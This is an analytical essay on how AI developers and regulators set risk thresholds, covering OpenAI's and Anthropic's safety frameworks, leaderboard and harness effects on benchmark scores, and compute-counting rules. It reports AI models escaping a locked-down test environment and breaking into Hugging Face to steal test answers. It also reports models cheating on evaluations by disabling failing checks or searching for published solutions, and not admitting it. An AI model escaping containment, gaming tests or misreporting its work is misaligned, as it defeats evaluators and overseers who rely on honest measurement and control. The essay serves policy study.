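OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project read the table correctly, OpenAI had probably broken its own rule.

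OpenAI's reading also made the outcome depend on long-range autonomy, which it had no robust tests for. It relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement, and a spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. OpenAI thus treated dangerous hacking skill as present because it couldn't rule it out, and autonomy as absent because it hadn't seen it. If it had applied the first standard to both abilities, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards, and if it had applied the second to both, it would not have rated the model High at all.

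There was some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested improved autonomy, and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the framework's threshold is higher. The model must be able to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without human direction, and trick people if the attack requires it.

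California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the charge appears to have followed. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions of the framework. Even if its reading was sincere, OpenAI published the clarification in the same document that announced the release, when it already knew which reading would make the release compliant.

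### Whether a model had reached "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked-down test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

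Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several experts who thought that the breach met the framework's definition of Critical. A model can meet that definition in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.
- It devises and carries out a novel attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

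Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading covered the incident, because the model had worked on its own over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But Johnston also saw room for dispute, because "all severity levels" might require an exploit that gives control over the core of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the model had found one. The second definition looks easier to meet, although that depends on what counts as a novel attack and how well defended Hugging Face was.

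OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) responded indirectly by saying that the company had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High. It also said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the breach. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the first model the company had designated Critical, which means the unreleased model in the breach had never received that rating.

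The evidence on Astra was strong. It had a perfect score on a public test of exploit development. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, and Astra did far better than Sol there too. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Strictly counted, these are still fewer than the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's definition, but OpenAI read the definition broadly enough to include Astra. Someone who read it as broadly in July might have included the earlier model.

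Johnston also returned to the issue of misalignment safeguards. The models in the breach had reportedly operated independently for days, so they seemed to have long-range autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to apply the safeguards even under its own February interpretation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring at the time had focused on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

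### A halt that OpenAI could end

At the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it decides when the halt ends.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the breach, suspended work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and held back its largest planned training run. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. It resumed the large run on August 28 and declared Astra Critical on September 1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

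By the time OpenAI made the formal declaration, most of the delay was over. This order of events is consistent with a company taking precautions before it was sure, but also with one putting off the rating until it would have little effect on its plans. OpenAI's public warning on August 7 that it might have reached the threshold makes the first explanation more likely, because a company hoping to avoid the threshold would probably not have announced this.

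California's attorney general opened a formal investigation into the breach in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A lawsuit followed in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. If the case reaches judgment, a court might have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which OpenAI has so far decided for itself.

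In September, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A developer that can change a threshold's wording does not need to argue over it. Version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment, merged the two AI research thresholds, and made several other changes that Williams and Freund describe.

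Anthropic's old policy set strict safeguards by default, which the company could relax if competitors didn't have similar ones. The default safeguards are now weaker, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Protecting model weights from state-level attackers is now a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a commitment. The new policy also omits, without explanation, nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations. Anthropic added a category for sabotage by AI models and kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

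It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that might pose significant additional risk. Each report must assess the overall danger and explain why the company decided to proceed.

The promise to pause had never been unconditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they say the company failed to correct a widespread impression that the promise was binding.

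Karnofsky argued for the change partly because there may be a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone during that period might look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Karnofsky also argued that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Under the old policy, the goal of resisting jailbreaks led many departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise have neglected, but the goals for the next level were so far out of reach that they offered little guidance.

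Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic poor options once a threshold was close. The company could pause and fall behind, or use the exception and be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They think openly dropping a promise is better than leaving in place one that the company won't honour.

But Williams and Freund also have substantial objections. Without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and reporting high risk while defending the release won't cause the alarm that a pause would. Other developers may loosen their own promises without adding any reports. Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work. It still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must obtain an independent review only if a model is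 extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative but became more positive as they studied the policy. They conclude that its effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

Part of this disagreement concerns manipulation. If the burdensome consequences of meeting a threshold tempt a company to misjudge its models, easing those consequences should produce more honest judgements, but those judgements then have less effect. Consistent with this argument, Anthropic declared less than nine months after the rewrite that it had met the AI research threshold, which no longer carried an implied pause. One declaration is weak evidence, because AI research also sped up during those months, and the company might have said the same under the old rules.

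### OpenAI's changing rules

OpenAI had loosened its own framework earlier. Before April 2025, it said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. It then decided it could release a model rated High with adequate safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing one rated Critical if a rival had already released something similar. Under the framework, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any such adjustment, find that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

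In the same rewrite, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. No score on a persuasion test can now trigger a safeguard under the framework, even if the test is accurate.

In May 2026 OpenAI divided its promises between two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it handles the risks covered by California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties. Such a split could let a company keep its stricter promises where regulators can't enforce them. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53, while Fortune's report on the July breach called it voluntary.

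A larger revision followed the breach. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, by which time Astra may already have crossed that threshold.

Some of the new rules don't depend on capability scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and frontier training without live internet access. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff,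 and another before release.

If a rule applies to every frontier run, nobody has a reason to suppress a test score to avoid it. But OpenAI still decides which runs count as frontier runs and whether the safety argument is good enough, and it could bend those decisions instead.

### What staff can tell outside evaluators

Outsiders can check these judgements only if they learn how the company reached them. At Anthropic, staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports and report suspected violations anonymously. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. In the autumn, there was a public dispute over what they may pass on to an outside evaluator.

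On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

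The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public accounts don't establish who is right. A company developing powerful AI has good reasons, including security, to control sensitive information, and a researcher could break a reasonable rule with good intentions. The accounts also don't show that OpenAI misreported a test result.

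The dismissals could make manipulation easier to hide even if OpenAI was justified, because employees who saw a suppressed score might now be less willing to disclose it. If ten employees knew about the score and each one's chance of disclosing it fell from 5% to 2%, the chance that at least one of them would do so would fall from about 40% to about 18%.

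## Public benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of grading them, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. Anyone can look up a public score, which is easier than checking a developer's private tests. When a trigger depends on a public score, the developer no longer seems to control the measurement.

To produce a score, someone chooses a version of a model and connects it to a harness, the software that gives it tasks, carries out its actions and manages its memory. A program, another model or a crowd of people then grades the results. A developer can enter whichever version scores best, train it on material that resembles the test, or argue for a favourable harness. A model may also exploit faults in the grading without anyone at the company intending it.

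### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Neither the EU nor any American state with a frontier AI law has set a benchmark score at which duties begin. The EU comes closest, since Article 51 of the AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Benchmark results are also among the Annex XIII criteria that the Commission uses when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The other criteria include the model's size, training data, training compute and number of users. The annex doesn't name any benchmark, set a pass mark or weight the criteria.

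A benchmark score is therefore evidence that officials weigh, and one misleading score need not decide the outcome. But the Act gives some developers a reason to prefer low scores. A small, efficient model that scores very well might receive a designation that its training compute alone would not trigger. A developer above the compute threshold can argue under Article 52 that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and poor benchmark results would support that argument.

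### Picking the best of 27

Most of the evidence on public scores concerns attempts to raise them. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each entry's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, excluding ties. Companies advertise their rank, and some prediction markets pay out on it.

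*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected random comparisons from the site to identify models that companies were testing under false names. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

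Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 variants would have helped Meta even if all of them were equally good. Each score contains some random error, because it depends on which users voted and what they asked. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 27 scores is on average about 2 standard deviations above the true value. With two scores the average gap is about 0.56 standard deviations, and with 50 it is about 2.25.

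To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from this noise.

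The noisier the scores, the larger the benefit. The copies had margins of error of about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 from 27 tests.

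Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report the result inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their description of the simulation. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers set arbitrarily. For 10 variants to produce a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the voting noise.

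Real variants do differ in quality, however. In another experiment, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. If variants' scores had a standard deviation of 34 points, two chosen at random would differ by 38 points on average, though one pair is very little evidence for that estimate.

New votes shrink the part of the advantage that comes from luck. If a company picks the winning variant after 3,000 votes and users then cast another 27,000 that count equally, only a tenth of the lucky margin remains. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A trigger that used the score on release day would still include most of the error.

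Further voting doesn't remove a real difference between variants. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies and users find the best model. This makes sense if the company releases the winning variant, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matches the one customers can use. For example, Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released for download.

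The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no academic laboratory doing so. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can submit as many models as its capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and started asking questions when one of its models seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena was defending its own product. But LMArena did not dispute the count of 27, and its own figures confirm that selection raises scores, at least for a while.

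### Training for the test

Companies also learn from the prompts that users submit. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received about 30%. Popular models appear more often, and each additional variant collects more prompts.

To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but with different shares from the Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions that resemble the Arena's. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

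LMArena objects that this doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed list of questions. The objection is fair. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but that correlation comes from comparing models in general and might be weaker for a model trained specifically for this kind of question.

Truong and colleagues show that a public test can mislead even when no test question gets into the training data. A developer that knows which kinds of task the test includes can concentrate on them and neglect the rest.

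In a hypothetical example, people care equally about four skills, but a public benchmark tests only two. A developer has 100 units of effort, and its model's score on each skill is 10 times the square root of the effort spent on it. If the developer spends 25 units on each skill, the model scores 50 on all of them. If it splits all its effort equally between the two tested skills, the benchmark score rises to 71, even if the developer has never seen the test questions, but the average over all four skills falls to 35.

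Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, no fixed and published test can guarantee that the developer will build the best model for society. Under any such test, some possible set of tasks and priorities would give the developer an incentive to build a worse model. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is in practice, and it may be small if the benchmark covers most of what matters.

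Hiding which tasks will come up helps, but the protection wears off as the evaluator publishes results. Suppose there are F tasks in total and the evaluator draws k of them in each round. Truong and colleagues prove that, after t rounds, the loss from the developer's specialisation is at most

4B × kt/(kt + F),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on one task. The average loss can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee becomes useless once kt reaches a third of F. With 1,000 tasks and 50 per round, that happens in the seventh round. Drawing fewer tasks makes the guarantee last longer but the scores noisier. Halving the noise takes about four times as many tasks per round, which uses up the guarantee four times as fast. The researchers' solution is for the evaluator to keep finding new kinds of task.

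Their model assumes that the developer wants a high score. A developer that wanted a low score could exploit the same gap by weakening its AI system on the published tasks and leaving similar, untested abilities intact.

### One model at 70% and 100%

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, show how much the harness can affect a score. The benchmark puts models into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

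Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 80%, but didn't specify the harness. Astra would be 20 points over the threshold or almost 10 points under it. The choice would also decide which companies had to act:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Trigger at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% | Fires only with the adapted harness |
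| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% | Fires with either |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Fires only with the adapted harness |

Faisal gives all of these figures except the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* lists only one score per model, and for the other two models it lists the adapted score. With the standard harness, only Anthropic would have to act, by a margin of just over one point.

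The harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from one move to the next. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger gap for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

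Scores also depend on the reasoning setting, which controls how long the model may think. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on every setting. If a trigger specified the standard harness but not the reasoning setting, the developer could still shift the score by about 45 percentage points.

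OpenAI had pressed for a different setup before either model came out. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

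OpenAI gained from this argument, and it later advertised the 99.9% score in *GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI also had a good case, because its products use the same two settings. ARC Prize had a good reason for the standard harness too, because companies are easier to compare when they all use the same simple interface. It decided to report both results with labels. A trigger meant to detect danger should probably use a harness close to what users have, since a model that can remember its plans in practice is more capable than one that can't.

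The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that ARC Prize published both numbers on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, and that nobody had to falsify anything to produce either one. If 80% brought expensive duties, OpenAI could switch to defending the standard harness, using ARC Prize's own arguments for it.

### Full marks without solving a task

Grading faults can raise scores just as much. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley audited eight influential benchmarks for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. According to Research & Development World, their agent scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. The researchers blamed a failure to isolate the tests from the systems taking them. They had set out to exploit the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary models cheat.

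Some benchmark faults reward a model for doing nothing. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reported that an agent that took no action beat OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, which includes some impossible tasks and counted an empty response to them as a success. Fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, changed 24% of the rankings. Kang's team also checked ten popular benchmarks and reported on the ddkang blog that seven contained shortcuts or impossible tasks.

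The US standards institute NIST has evidence on how often models exploit such faults unprompted. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search the records of its own past tests, and staff checked the successful cases by hand. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish between finding the answer somewhere improper and fooling the grader. They count both as cheating, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule, because either makes the measurement less valid.

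CAISI found GPT-5 searching the internet for published solutions to hacking challenges and submitting the answers. On another test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but it instead flooded the server with random data until it crashed. In a software test, o4-mini disabled the failing check instead of fixing the bug.

Successful cheating was usually rare. It accounted for at least 0.3% of the records on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, about the same on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. Even 4.8% is small compared with the harness gap on ARC-AGI-3, but it could matter for a model close to a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity and its predecessor lower, and the two models' CVE-Bench scores differed by only 3 points. OpenAI used a different version of the test and newer models, and CVE-Bench's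 developers have since closed several loopholes, so the 4.8% rate may not apply to OpenAI's scores.

Failed attempts were much more common than successes, and the models in CAISI's study are now old. NIST's *Background* describes an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, had tried to cheat. According to CyberScoop, the models did not reliably admit this when asked. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, disclosed the same month, was an extreme case.

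Closing loopholes can change scores substantially. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks. Models can also exploit AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else.

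### When a high score also brings duties

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores that are too high, because companies picked their best variants or models exploited faulty graders. Even the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 began because OpenAI thought a score was too low. None of these studies documents a developer lowering a public benchmark score to avoid a legal duty.

That is weak evidence about how developers would behave under a benchmark trigger, because they have had little reason to lower their scores. The nearest case is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report. OpenAI justified this by pointing to its own stronger models, but there is no sign that it had lowered GPT-4.1's results.

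Lower public scores would reduce sales, which would limit how much developers suppress them. Suppose crossing a threshold costs a developer $200 million, and each point of public score is worth $25 million in sales. Lowering the score to avoid the threshold would then be profitable only if the model scored less than 8 points above it. Most developers well above the threshold would accept the duties and advertise their scores. The overall bias might therefore remain upward even if some scores bunched just below the threshold.

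However, a developer might not have to give up the sales. It could advertise the result from an adapted harness and give regulators the result from a standard harness, and both results would be accurate.

A developer could also use private variants to get a lower score. Suppose a trigger fires at an Arena score of 1,300, and the developer's model has a true score of 1,310. With a standard deviation of 11 points, a single entry has about an 18% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer enters 27 identical copies, the chance that at least one scores below it is 1 − 0.82²⁷, or more than 99%. The developer could then publish that score and sell the same model.

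Companies might also change which errors they look for. OpenAI looked for faults in ARC-AGI-3's harness because the low score surprised it. If a high score triggered safety duties, a company would have more reason to investigate scores that seemed too high, and could ignore a broken task that its model should have solved. The score would then be too low even if every correction the company reported was right.

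## Training compute and company size as thresholds

A developer can't lower a model's training compute count by testing carelessly, because counting the operations used to train a model requires no test harness, grader or judgement about what a novice could do with it. But the developer can try to influence which operations are counted, and a threshold like 10^25 operations leaves more room for that than it seems to.

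### Estimating the count

For most language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

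The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let developers in the EU estimate training compute from hardware use. Developers multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. In one example, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, the training run above would occupy 20,000 chips for about 84 days.

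The formula is meant for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct method counts only the active parameters and gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, well above it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why regulators like this indicator. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cloud companies can help verify the amount without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one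 at present, partly because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number.

### Duties in four laws

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the EU's 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's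 first requests for information*.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that trains a model above this threshold must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer also passes the revenue threshold, it must publish its safety framework and risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

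According to a Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Illinois law expressly includes development among the activities that trigger duties, whereas the EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The commentary argues that this exclusion leaves unclear which duties applied to the unreleased model in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. If so, a developer could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP, use it only internally, and dispute whether the Act covers it. California and New York avoid part of this problem by defining a frontier developer as one that has started training a large enough model, although their main disclosure duties still begin with release.

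### A model on either side of the line

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model was also trained on synthetic data (text generated by another model), and that generating this text took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, took another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The original training run alone is 28% below the American threshold, but including these two steps brings the total to 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 7% above it.

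Under the California and New York laws, the compute count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Neither law mentions synthetic data. If the compute used to generate it is excluded, the model's count is 8.7 × 10^25 and the developer has no obligations under either law. The developer could argue that generating the text was preparation for training, and a regulator could reply that the list isn't exhaustive. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle this because the law gives it broad rulemaking authority (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

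*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such disputes. The main one is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, even if it didn't contribute directly to the final model. That puts the example above the threshold. The total also includes compute used for abandoned versions of the model and for training any "teacher" model whose answers the new one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

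Two of the principles exempt the compute behind open models and data that developers obtained for free from others, since the figure may be unknown and everyone has access to those models and data anyway. But a company could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and counting only the compute it used afterwards, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute behind anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months.

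The other exemption covers work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exemption, a threshold would discourage safety work, but the exemption also means that how a developer classifies its training can determine whether it crosses the threshold. If the developer in the example classified two-thirds of its reinforcement learning as safety training, its count would fall to 9.7 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies may present ordinary improvements as safety work, and would require a rigorous justification that an auditor could check.

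They would also allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as when a developer pays to use another company's model, but would require an itemised report explaining every estimate and exemption. They want governments to update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly. Finally, they propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could trigger duties on its own. Text from human writers is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot of it, so a developer could lower one total by raising the other.

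### The industry's method

Casper and colleagues knew of only one other source of public guidance when they wrote, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. In 2024 the Forum recommended counting only end-to-end training, adapting the calculation to the context, and leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories.

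The objection is stronger for discarded branches than for recomputation. Training five versions and keeping the best one gives a developer a better model, just as testing 27 variants could give Meta a better leaderboard score. Recomputation means discarding intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again when needed. Repeating the whole prediction step would add two operations per parameter per token, raising the total for the example's original run from 7.2 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model would be no more capable, so counting the repeated operations makes compute a worse measure of danger.

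Both sides have a stake in the thresholds. The Forum represents companies subject to them. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds the other two authors' fellowships.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how misleading a narrow count can be. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much higher.

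They are probably right about the total, but R1 may not be the main reason. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, and in September 2025 it put the additional training at only $294,000. A bigger omission was probably the cost of earlier research and experiments, which DeepSeek's technical report openly excluded from the figure. DeepSeek also had no threshold to avoid, so the case isn't an example of manipulating a trigger. It does show that a company can publish an accurate figure that many readers take for the cost of the whole project.

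### The Commission's counting rules

The Commission's guidelines, published five months after that paper, start from a similar rule. Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several existing models, it must add up the compute that trained them. But the Commission exempts several activities that Casper and colleagues want to include.

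| Use of compute | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Count | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count | Count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Count | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Count | Leave out | Not mentioned |
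| Recomputation to save memory | Count | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Leave out if it only reduces risk | Count | Count, as fine-tuning |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned |

The example model's total is more than ten times the EU threshold, and its original training run alone is about seven times the threshold, so none of these differences would change its status in the EU. They would matter for a model trained with a tenth of the compute, whose total of 1.07 × 10^25 would be just above the threshold. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer could reduce the total to 8.7 × 10^24, below the threshold, by publishing its data. However, this would also give the data to its competitors.

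The largest gap is probably that a distilled model's compute count excludes the compute used to train its teacher, the larger model it learns from. Distillation can give a small model much of its teacher's ability. The Act at least covers the teacher if the developer releases both models, but if the developer keeps the teacher for internal use, both might escape the presumption of systemic risk.

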